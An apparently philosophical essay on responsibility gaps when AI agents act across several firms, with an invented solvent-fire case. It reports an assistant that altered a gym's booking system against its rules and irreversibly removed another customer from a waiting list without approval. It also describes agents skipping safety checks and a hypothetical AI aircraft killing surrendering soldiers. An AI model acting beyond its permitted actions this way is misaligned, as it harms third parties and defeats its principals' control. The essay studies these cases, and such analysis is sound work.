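# Responsibility gaps when autonomous AI agents act across organizational boundaries

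## AI agents, chains of firms and the kinds of responsibility

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to be responsible, though no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers took up the subject in the 2000s, when machines that learn from data began to behave in ways no programmer had specified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Andreas Matthias claimed in 2004 that the gap grows as people lose direct control over what their machines do.

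AI agents add a second difficulty, because one task, such as restocking a warehouse, can now run through the software of four or five firms. If someone is harmed as a result, they need compensation and an explanation, but many parties contributed to the harm and none is obviously responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to find anyone responsible for an outcome because many people each contributed a little to it.

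### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as calling tools, sending messages or paying. The definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* is close to this one: it covers systems that sense their surroundings and, partly on their own and with the help of tools, act to reach particular goals. (The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, keeps the term "agentic AI" for several such agents that divide a task among themselves. Most writers are less strict.)

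An agent is usually built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from four other countries, the rest of the agent consists of external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. These parts work in a loop. A controlling program sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request, for instance to look up a price. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. A new email or a change in a database can start the loop without a person. Some agents also create other agents to do parts of the job.

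*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products, sets a stricter test. A product had to work with little oversight, handle a broad goal without step-by-step instructions (in practice, make at least three tool calls by itself), change things outside the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. The ability to change things matters most for responsibility because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice typically does harm through a person who could have checked it before acting. Here, as in the Index, words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply nothing about a mind.

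In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, the principal, as a purchasing manager acts for her employer. Calling an AI system an "agent" does not make it a legal agent.

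### How one task comes to pass through several firms

An agent chain is one task that runs through models, tools or AI agents belonging to different firms. The chain usually starts inside the product, because most firms that sell agents rent the underlying model from another company. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only the leading American laboratories and some Chinese firms run their own models. A developer is a firm that builds an AI model or an AI agent, so the agent's seller and its model supplier are both developers. The deployer is the customer who uses the agent for its own purposes.

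Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other, but only six products supported it at the end of 2025, all of them for businesses. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports working deployments in supply chains, finance and insurance, and a companion protocol for payments. This is the project's own press release, and the number of supporting organizations doesn't show how many orders agents place through A2A. However widely it is used, A2A lets agents delegate work to each other without sharing internal memory. Two firms' agents can therefore agree on a deal while neither firm sees the instructions or intermediate steps on the other side.

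Control is divided even within a single product. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, lets businesses assemble agents from templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. The platform and the customer build the agent jointly, and Staufer and colleagues write that "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". By default, HubSpot asks for human approval of an action, but agents that start automatically can work without it. ChatGPT Agent is simpler because OpenAI supplies both the model and the program around it, but OpenAI still has limited control over outside tools. With five of the 30 products, users cannot easily step in once a run has begun.

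Purchasing agents that bargain with other firms' agents are probably still rare, and the growth in agents is mostly at large companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. At organizations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40 percent of respondents reported that they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses and put the share using AI of any kind at roughly 18 percent. Sourcing was among the functions least likely to involve it. Part of the gap between the surveys reflects firm size, since the Census figure rises to 32 percent when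 firms are weighted by employment.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

In ordinary speech, "responsibility" refers to several different relations between a person and a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions causality, blameworthiness, accountability, liability and role-responsibility as notions that overlap with moral responsibility, and philosophers still disagree about the boundaries between them. This section distinguishes five kinds of responsibility.

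Causing a harm is the weakest kind of responsibility. A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure and hits a cyclist has caused the injury, but nobody would blame her. Culpability means deserving blame or punishment for a wrong, as a driver does if she hits a cyclist while typing a message. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one is to blame. A hospital director owes the family an account of a death in surgery even if all the staff did their jobs well. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can also exist without blame. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for its bite even if she was careful. The last kind is the duty to prevent harm, which a lifeguard has even on a day when no swimmer gets into trouble.

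Culpability has the most demanding conditions. A person can deserve blame only for what was sufficiently under their control (the control condition) and only for what they knew or should have known (the knowledge condition). The encyclopedia adds a third condition, that the person acted freely, which rules out blaming someone who was coerced.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to make the distinction between causing and knowing precise enough to compute. Let Pr[ω | τ] be the probability of a harm ω given the sequence of events τ, and let τ₋ₚ be the same sequence with the relevant decisions of party p removed or neutralized. The causal contribution of p is then

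κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ].

If the harm had a probability of 0.9 with a firm's decision and 0.2 without it, the firm's contribution, κ, is 0.7. Hu and colleagues assign a firm no share of responsibility, however large its κ, if a reasonably informed actor in its role could not have foreseen the harm. They concede that investigators cannot observe κ directly and would have to estimate it from logs and reruns.

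Their scheme has one more step, which assigns whatever share the individual parties do not bear to institutions that could have closed the gap and failed to. The shares therefore always add up to one. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps will deny that they must, and the formula cannot settle that dispute because it assumes that they do.

The other kinds of responsibility do not all share the conditions of culpability, so a gap in one need not be a gap in another. If no one could have foreseen what an agent did, the knowledge condition fails for everybody, and there may be no one to blame. The victim can still be compensated, because a legislature can require whoever ran the software to pay, much as it can require owners to pay for harm their dogs cause. Conversely, a firm that recklessly releases a dangerous agent deserves blame even if by luck the agent hurts no one, and then there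 is no injury to compensate.

Answerability can fail even when other kinds of responsibility are met. An insurer might pay a claim in full within a week while nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which several agents, each with a narrow task, jointly approve payments, and fragmented logs make it hard to find the component or design choice behind an error. Rerunning the agent may not reveal the cause, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. If the cause remains unknown, the same fault may affect the next customer, even after the first has been compensated.

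Forward-looking duties also differ because they change with what people learn. If no one could have foreseen the first accident, perhaps no one is culpable for it. But a firm that now knows of the fault and can correct it has a duty to do so. If it does nothing, it can hardly plead ignorance after a second accident. Anyone who claims there is a responsibility gap therefore has to say which kind of responsibility is missing and when.

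### The wrong solvent

The solvent case is invented and is not based on any real firm, product or accident, but its setting is fairly ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate also uses a purchasing agent in one of its scenarios. Unlike the solvent case, that scenario involves an attacker who causes the trouble.

A manufacturer (the buyer) cleans its metal parts in a bath of solvent warmed to 30 °C. The usual solvent's flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to catch fire, is 45 °C. The buyer uses an AI purchasing agent from a software vendor, which built it on an AI lab's model. Months ago, the buyer's purchasing manager gave the agent a standing instruction to keep the bath supplied at the lowest cost, and to accept an equivalent product if the usual one was out of stock.

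One Monday the solvent runs low, and the stock system starts the purchasing agent without anyone's involvement. The usual product is unavailable, so the agent queries a catalogue firm's tool, which returns a substitute with a listed flash point of 46 °C. That figure is out of date, because the supplier changed the formula three weeks earlier and the new liquid has a flash point of 15 °C. The purchasing agent contacts the supplier's sales agent, which confirms that the product is suitable for degreasing metal. This is true of wiping parts by hand in a ventilated room. The sales agent also attaches the current safety data sheet, which gives the correct flash point, but the purchasing agent does not compare it with the buyer's product record. The two agents settle on a price of 3,800 euros. No human approves the order, because the buyer requires approval only above 5,000 euros.

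The new drums carry the same flame symbol as the old ones, and a worker fills the bath as usual. The vapour catches fire, injuring a haulage company's driver who has come to collect finished parts. The driver's loss is 60,000 euros, and the damage to the buyer's plant is 200,000 euros.

| Firm | What it knew | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Lab (the model) | Its model sometimes skips checks in long tasks, and it had warned customers of this. It knew nothing of the buyer or the solvent. | The model's training and updates, and its terms of use. It could not see or stop this order. |
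| Vendor (the purchasing agent) | Some customers buy chemicals with the agent. In tests the agent had occasionally accepted substitutes without reading the data sheet. | The agent's design, default settings and connected tools. It offered a data-sheet check as an option and could have made it compulsory. |
| Catalogue firm (the lookup tool) | Suppliers' changes can take a month to reach its entries. It did not know what any customer would do with a product. | The accuracy of its entries, and whether each one carried a date. |
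| Supplier (the sales agent and the solvent) | The new formula and its flash point. It did not know that the buyer heated its bath. | The sales agent's questions and answers, the notice it gave of the new formula, and whether to sell. |
| Buyer (the deployer) | The temperature of the bath, and that the agent could accept substitutes. It did not know that this substitute had a new formula. | The instruction, the approval limit, the optional check, the inspection of deliveries, and whether to use the agent at all. |

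The substitute liquid was dangerous because it could ignite at 15 °C and the bath was at 30 °C. The buyer's staff knew the temperature of the bath and the supplier's staff knew when the liquid could ignite, but no person knew both. Only the purchasing agent had both the buyer's product record and the supplier's data sheet in its files, and comparing them would have shown that the substitute was not equivalent.

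Contracts, too, link only some of the firms. The buyer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the lab and another with the catalogue firm. It is arguable either way whether the two agents' exchange formed a contract between the buyer and the supplier. The driver has no contract with any of the five firms.

Each firm could have made the fire less likely by acting differently, so by Hu and colleagues' measure each is arguably among its causes. Culpability is much less clear, since every firm had some knowledge and some control but can point to something it lacked. Answerability is limited because the vendor holds the purchasing agent's log and the supplier holds the sales agent's, so neither can explain the whole exchange alone. The question of who should pay differs for the two losses. The driver had no part in the arrangement, while the buyer, which suffered the larger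 loss, chose the agent, set the 5,000-euro limit and left the optional check switched off.

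## The argument from lost control and foresight

Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines, where the operator is in control because he knows, from a manual or common knowledge, what the machine will do in normal use. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Matthias argues that a learning machine fits neither pattern, because it can harm someone while working as its maker intended, and the operator could not have learned from any manual what it was going to do.

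Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the particular facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does in that situation.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. There is no other candidate, so no one is responsible.

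Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is much more persuasive about culpability than about liability.

### From written rules to learning

Most of Matthias's paper supports step 2. He describes a series of programming techniques, each of which takes some control away from the designer.

| Technique | What happens to the designer's control |
|---|---|
| Program written line by line | The designer can inspect every statement, and any error is the designer's own. |
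| Expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules | The designer no longer sets the order of the steps, but can still read and correct the rules. |
| Neural network | The designer cannot read what the network has stored, because it is spread across numerical weights. Only tests reveal it. |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | The system keeps changing while in use, so testing is never complete and the designer has to allow errors. |
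| Genetic programming, which varies and selects programs automatically | The designer no longer writes the program at all. |
| Autonomous agent | The system acts out of the designer's sight, and the designer may hear of a fault too late to step in. |

Reinforcement learning shows the problem best. Matthias imagines a ninety-floor office tower with lifts that adapt to traffic. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the system should learn to leave idle lifts there, and afterwards it should stop. It learns by trying things out, so it will inevitably make some mistakes, even if the designers can prove that its performance will eventually approach the optimum. If one of these mistakes strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which could not have predicted or prevented that delay.

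The makers of the purchasing agent in the solvent case have lost less control than this, since nothing the agent learned at the buyer's plant contributed to the fire. But the agent's model is a neural network, and nobody at the lab or the vendor can tell from the weights whether it will open a given data sheet. The agent also placed the order while no one was watching.

The argument looks weakest in two of Matthias's footnotes. In one, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. In the other, he considers the reply that designers can at least predict performance statistically. He answers that even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their optimum, this doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help to assign responsibility. He seems to dismiss the statistics too quickly. A firm that installs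 1,000 lifts on those figures should expect about 30 to fall outside that range. Even without knowing which ones, it knows enough to decide whether to install the lifts and what to tell the tenants.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar result by ruling out each candidate for responsibility in turn. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but the reason does not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

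Sparrow would blame the programmers if they were negligent, but not otherwise, for two reasons. First, the makers may have disclosed that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever uses it takes on the responsibility. Second, a machine that learns from its surroundings can make choices its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

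The commander is a harder case, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible when they do. Sparrow agrees that the officer would also be responsible for an autonomous weapon if it were merely unpredictable. But he thinks a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. On this view, blaming the officer would mean blaming them for the weapon's decision.

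Sparrow argues that holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if it could properly be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that moves other people. A machine capable of such suffering would have the moral standing of a soldier, so sending it to war to spare soldiers' lives would be pointless.

Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite practical conclusions. Matthias believes society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong.

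Sparrow does not apply his argument to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still like artillery. He also never explains what autonomy adds to unpredictability, and admits that its nature "must remain somewhat mysterious". This makes the argument hard to extend to commercial software. Unless the buyer can explain what its purchasing agent has beyond unpredictability, the artillery comparison applies and implies that the buyer is responsible.

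Step 4 has more support. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's claim that punishing a machine makes no sense, but most of his other critics accept that present machines are not culpable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, agrees that only a being that blame can affect can be a candidate for it, but adds that this is not enough, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, require an ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them, which they assume machines lack.

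### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control and asks what exactly a commander controls. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she does not give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

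Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a group of surrendering soldiers by mistake. She did not control that particular bombing, because in a similar situation the drone might have bombed something else, or nothing. But her order did determine that the drone would be on patrol and would bomb some target or none. The mistaken bombing was one of the possibilities this included, so she controlled the risk of it.

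Himmelreich uses two further cases to show that this can be enough. In one, a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. He has no control over which one dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him on that ground. Most commanders don't have the killer's bad intentions, and neither does the person in the second case, the head of a mountain rescue team. She sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. She must answer for the decision to take the risk. Whether she also deserves blame depends on the evidence she had and on whether she was negligent or reckless.

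The argument's weakness is that outcome B is very easy to control. Anyone who starts a car controls whether it is on the road and either hits someone or hits no one. Controlling a risk therefore removes an obstacle to blaming the commander but gives no positive reason to blame her. Himmelreich accepts this. He claims only that she meets one necessary condition, and he sets the knowledge condition aside. If he is right, lost control leaves no gap in answerability, but culpability is still undecided.

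Other writers locate the control differently. Himmelreich credits Sven Nyholm with the idea that a person can be responsible for a machine as a supervisor is for a subordinate, though Nyholm did not develop it into a full theory. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for a form of control that preserves responsibility as machines become more autonomous. Himmelreich reads their account as requiring the machine to respond to moral reasons, and so as requiring more of the machine and less of the commander than his own account does.

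### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of harm

A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure is not to blame for hitting a cyclist. The handbook chapter changes the case so that the driver knows she has epilepsy. She has no more control of the car during the seizure than the first driver had, and she could not have known that it would happen on this trip. But she knew the danger, weighed it and drove anyway, so she is a proper candidate for blame.

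The chapter replies to Matthias in the same way. The occupant of a self-driving car cannot predict when or where it will crash, or what it will do just before. But the kinds of accident are limited, and they obviously include hitting a cyclist, which an owner should know. Matthias's first step is stricter than the usual knowledge condition, because it requires knowledge of the particular facts and leaves out what a person should have known. Under the usual condition, an owner can be at fault even if the machine is unpredictable in each case.

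People can disagree about how finely to describe a kind of harm, and courts face much the same difficulty with foreseeability in negligence law. "Something will go wrong" covers every accident, so foreseeing that cannot be enough. "The agent will order a liquid with a flash point of 15 °C" is so narrow that nobody could have foreseen it. A reasonable test seems to be whether foreseeing the harm under a given description would have suggested a precaution. "The agent may accept an unsuitable substitute" passes this test because the obvious precaution is to read the data sheet.

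By that standard, all of Matthias's main examples are foreseeable. A Mars rover that picks its own route may fall into a hole, and adaptive lifts may strand a passenger. A system for diagnosing lung cancer gives some healthy people a false alarm, which its designers knew would happen because they had tuned it to avoid missing cancers. His most surprising case is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a small child. Even that accident is not far-fetched for a toy that changes its own gait in a family's living room. If the designers in these cases are blameless, it is because the risk was worth taking and they took proper care, not because the machine was unpredictable.

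### Blame for the decision to deploy

A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a collision, but he could have left the car at home, and philosophers trace his blame to his earlier choice to take it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that blame for a crash can also fall on someone other than the driver, such as a saboteur who cut the brakes. They distinguish a system's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine has no operators, but its enablers may be to blame indirectly.

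Sparrow would probably answer with the example of child soldiers. He thinks they are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them, but too immature to be culpable, so no one is responsible when they kill civilians. The handbook chapter uses the same example but concludes that the officer who armed the child is responsible. The chapter's judgment is more natural, but the example proves less than it seems to, because arming a child is already wrong, whatever happens next, while buying software to order supplies is not.

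Tracing can carry blame back to a decision only if there was something wrong with the decision. The handbook chapter's claim that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it, and may face punishment if harm follows, is therefore too broad. All motorists know that cars can hit people, so the claim implies that even careful motorists may be punished after an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a better view. They compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. She also chose to drive, but she is not to blame because she was neither negligent nor reckless. Deploying an unpredictable system is also under the deployer's control, and the deployer is to blame when the risk is too high or the precautions are too few.

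Matthias could reply that deployment is not really a choice. He thinks modern societies need learning machines for tasks such as traffic control, and that human supervision is often impossible in principle or for economic reasons. Himmelreich restricts his argument to commanders who could have decided not to deploy, so tracing is weaker where there is no real alternative. But "economic reasons" usually means that checking would cost more than the firm wants to spend, and that is a choice about risk.

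Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose instead that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, through a kind of "blank check". This answers Sparrow's worry that blaming the officer would be unfair, at least if she volunteers freely. It would also ensure that someone gives an account and makes amends. But it probably could not create culpability, because offering to take the blame for a careful decision does not make a person deserve it.

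### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine harms someone, either the harm was a blameless accident or some designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame.

They also argue in their 2024 paper that the idea of a gap is incoherent. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

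The conclusion follows, but only for that definition. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* borrows a looser one from Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, on which a gap exists when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but there is no one they could appropriately hold to account. This definition doesn't imply that blame is fitting, so it involves no contradiction. Veluwenkamp has since become less dismissive. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he still finds the current concept defective, but he proposes splitting it into two more precise ones rather than abandoning it.

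A second objection from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks is more damaging. Sparrow's case assumes that a human pilot would have faced trial, and Himmelreich builds a similar comparison into his definition of a gap. But if a machine is not a moral agent, a young child is arguably the better comparison, and no one thinks there is a responsibility gap when a toddler breaks something. The comparison with an adult can still help show how much care a job requires. If a competent purchasing clerk would have read the data sheet before accepting a substitute, that is evidence that whoever or whatever does the job should read it too.

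Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to possess or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognize and act on moral reasons. A machine can emulate it by behaving as a careful agent would, without understanding why. In practice, a machine has a control gap when it exposes others to an unacceptable risk, and the people who build and regulate it have a duty to close the gap, perhaps through better engineering, human control or rules about where it may operate.

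This is an improvement because it directs attention to decisions made before the accident. However, it does not determine how much risk is acceptable, and the vendor and the buyer would surely disagree about that. The examples of enablers also leave out the deployer, which in business often sets an agent's permissions.

### Where the argument still holds

After these objections, Matthias's argument applies only to harms of a kind that nobody could have foreseen, where everyone took due care. The handbook chapter concedes that there may be a gap in such cases. A careful firm that causes a foreseeable kind of harm is not culpable either, but it knowingly took a risk and can be asked to justify it. When the harm was unforeseeable, no one made a decision about that risk, so there is much less to justify. People who speak of a "retribution gap" believe that the absence of a culprit is a loss,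 but that is a separate question.

It is hard to know how many such cases there are. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) examines harms that no one foresaw, a larger group than harms that no one could have foreseen. Any example a writer invents in advance is foreseeable to some degree. The number of unforeseeable harms also shrinks as incidents become public. After the news report about the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, a firm that gives an agent access to a booking system ought to consider that its agent could do something similar. But new tools and combinations of agents may bring new kinds of harm.

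The solvent fire falls outside this group because an unsuitable substitute is a foreseeable kind of mistake, even though no one could have predicted that the agent would order this liquid on that Monday. The vendor had seen the agent skip the data sheet in tests, so its decision to leave the check optional is the easiest to criticize, particularly if it kept the test results from its customers. The lab is in a better position because it had warned customers that its model sometimes skips checks. By Sparrow's reasoning about disclosed limitations, the vendor took on that risk by building on the model.

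The buyer controlled the risk in Himmelreich's sense. It decided to use the agent, knew that the bath was warm and left the check switched off. Its approval limit of 5,000 euros could catch expensive mistakes but not dangerous ones. Approval by a person might not have helped much anyway. Sparrow observes that a pilot who fires at a target identified by a computer still depends on the computer. Similarly, a manager who saw only the agent's summary would have read that the flash point was 46 °C. How much blame the buyer deserves depends largely on what the vendor had told it. If the vendor said nothing about the failed tests, the buyer has a partial excuse and the vendor deserves more blame.

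The catalogue firm and the supplier knew less about the danger, since neither knew that the buyer heated its solvent. But the catalogue firm knew its entries could be a month out of date, and the supplier knew it had just changed the formula. Neither needed to predict what an AI agent would do in order to see that a customer might rely on the old figure.

Now suppose the vendor had made the check compulsory, the buyer had required a chemist to approve every new solvent, and the catalogue and the supplier had both flagged the change. If the agent had still misread the sheet and the chemist had made an excusable slip, the firms would be like the sober driver. They would owe the injured man an explanation of why they had accepted the remaining risk, but they would not necessarily be to blame. Matthias's conclusion would hold in full only if the fire had started in a way that none of them could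 have thought to guard against.

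## Whether a missing culprit matters

Suppose the solvent had caught fire in a way none of the five firms could have foreseen. An insurer pays the injured driver his 60,000 euros, and nobody is to blame for his burns. Some philosophers think the lack of a culprit is itself a serious loss, for the driver or for society. Others think this was an accident, and that people have always had to live with accidents. Neither side objects to paying him, but they disagree about what else he could reasonably want.

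### The wish to punish

He might want a court to punish someone. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that autonomous machines will often leave this wish unsatisfied:

1. When something causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to punish it, or whoever they think is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the firms and programmers behind them.
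4. In many cases neither the robots nor the people behind them will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

By Danaher's standard, people deserve punishment only if they acted intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, so a retribution gap can exist even when someone is culpable. In the original solvent case, the vendor was arguably careless to leave the data-sheet check optional, but the driver might want a heavier punishment than carelessness deserves.

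Danaher considers a missing payer easier to deal with than a missing culprit, because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault, or a public fund can pay. No such rule can make a person deserve punishment. Danaher considers borrowing the military doctrine of command responsibility, so that a company's senior managers would answer for whatever its machines do. In the best-known precedent, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A strict rule of this kind would punish some managers who don't deserve it, and a more lenient one would leave the responsibility gap open.

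If punishment is right only when someone deserves it, and nobody does, then no one has escaped justice. Danaher concedes this, but worries that frustrated people may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in a legal system that can't find the wrongdoer they feel sure exists. He also sees an opportunity for those who would like courts to focus less on retribution. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, describes a reply from the philosopher Peter Königs, who thinks sanctions that aim to prevent future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice.

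Danaher might doubt that, because many people wanted to see bankers punished after the 2008 financial crisis and were not content with fines on banks. But those people believed that particular bankers had done wrong. The psychological research he relies on has the same limitation. It suggests that people punish rule-breakers, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. If people are that sensitive to blame, many should lose interest in punishment once they learn that nobody was at fault. Step 3 assumes that they will still want it, and this is the least supported part of the argument. The risk of scapegoating seems greatest before the facts are known, when a purchasing manager may be the only person the driver can name.

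### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the debate has focused too much on culprits. They distinguish four gaps. The gaps in moral and public accountability are gaps in what earlier sections called answerability. "Active responsibility" is a forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote good ends. The examples below come from the solvent case, but now the town's fire inspectors also use a private contractor's AI agent to decide which plants to visit.

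| Gap | What is missing | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Many people contribute and the system is hard to predict, so each has a legitimate excuse | Each firm can point to something it did not know about the liquid or the bath |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | Opaque models, trade secrets and long chains of decisions | The purchasing manager cannot tell the driver why the agent accepted the substitute |
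| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | Discretion passes from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies | The inspectors cannot say why their agent passed over the buyer's plant |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Unclear professional roles, a narrow focus on technical benefits, poor training, pressure from superiors | The vendor's engineers see the data-sheet check as a convenience, and none of them thinks chemical safety is their job |

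Learning machines are one of several causes of responsibility gaps. A large bureaucracy can produce the same gaps with ordinary software or no software at all. In public administration, for instance, caseworkers used to meet applicants and exercise some judgment. Much of that judgment now belongs to whoever translates the law into code, and the data may come from several organizations. As a result, a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may not know whom to ask for a correction.

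The last row differs in kind from the others. If the vendor's engineers have a duty to think about chemical safety and neglect it, that neglect isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. If they should have known better, they are culpable, so when there is a gap in active responsibility, there is often someone to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more persuasive when they argue that closing one gap may leave another open or even widen it. A scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault helps the driver, but a rich firm can treat the payments as a running cost. It also covers only harm that someone can prove. If the purchasing agent skips a thousand data sheets and no fire results, the vendor pays nothing. Better explanations of how a model works are not a complete remedy either, because they may come too late and reach only a few experts. They are also not always needed to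 assign blame, since a manager can be culpable for deploying a system that nobody can explain.

Their own remedy builds on the idea of meaningful human control. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person should understand the system's limits, know that others may call her to account for what it does, and be able to fulfill that role. Nobody in the solvent case quite fits this description, because the people who knew the agent's test results were not the ones who used it to buy solvent.

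### When nobody was careless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why responsibility gaps would be a problem. He defines a gap as a case where an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. Like other critics of Matthias, he holds that autonomy does not excuse carelessness, so an engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame if it injures bystanders.

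This leaves believers in responsibility gaps with an awkward choice. They can hold that autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is hard to believe. Or they can accept that gaps arise only when everyone took care, but then they have to explain what autonomy adds, because careful people are not usually to blame for accidents with ordinary machines either. Königs allows that such cases may exist but says nobody has described them clearly.

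He also doubts that gaps would do much damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share the common worry that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to be careful. But if only careful people escape it, the threat of blame still gives everyone a reason to take care. This works as long as others can tell the careful from the careless, and in an agent chain they often can't. If the logs are incomplete, a vendor that tested its agent for months may look just like one that never tested its agent. The lack of evidence then weakens incentives, even though there is a culprit. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* separates "epistemic responsibility gaps" from "control misalignments", and the epistemic gaps seem more likely to make firms careless.

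Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's comparison of learning machines to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. On this view, it could accept the same of machines if their makers reduce the risks to each person affected as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that this standard leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect. Courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions of what counts as proper care, but have become less willing to do so. This is a good objection about who should set the standard of care, but it doesn't show that anything is missing once a firm has met a fair standard.

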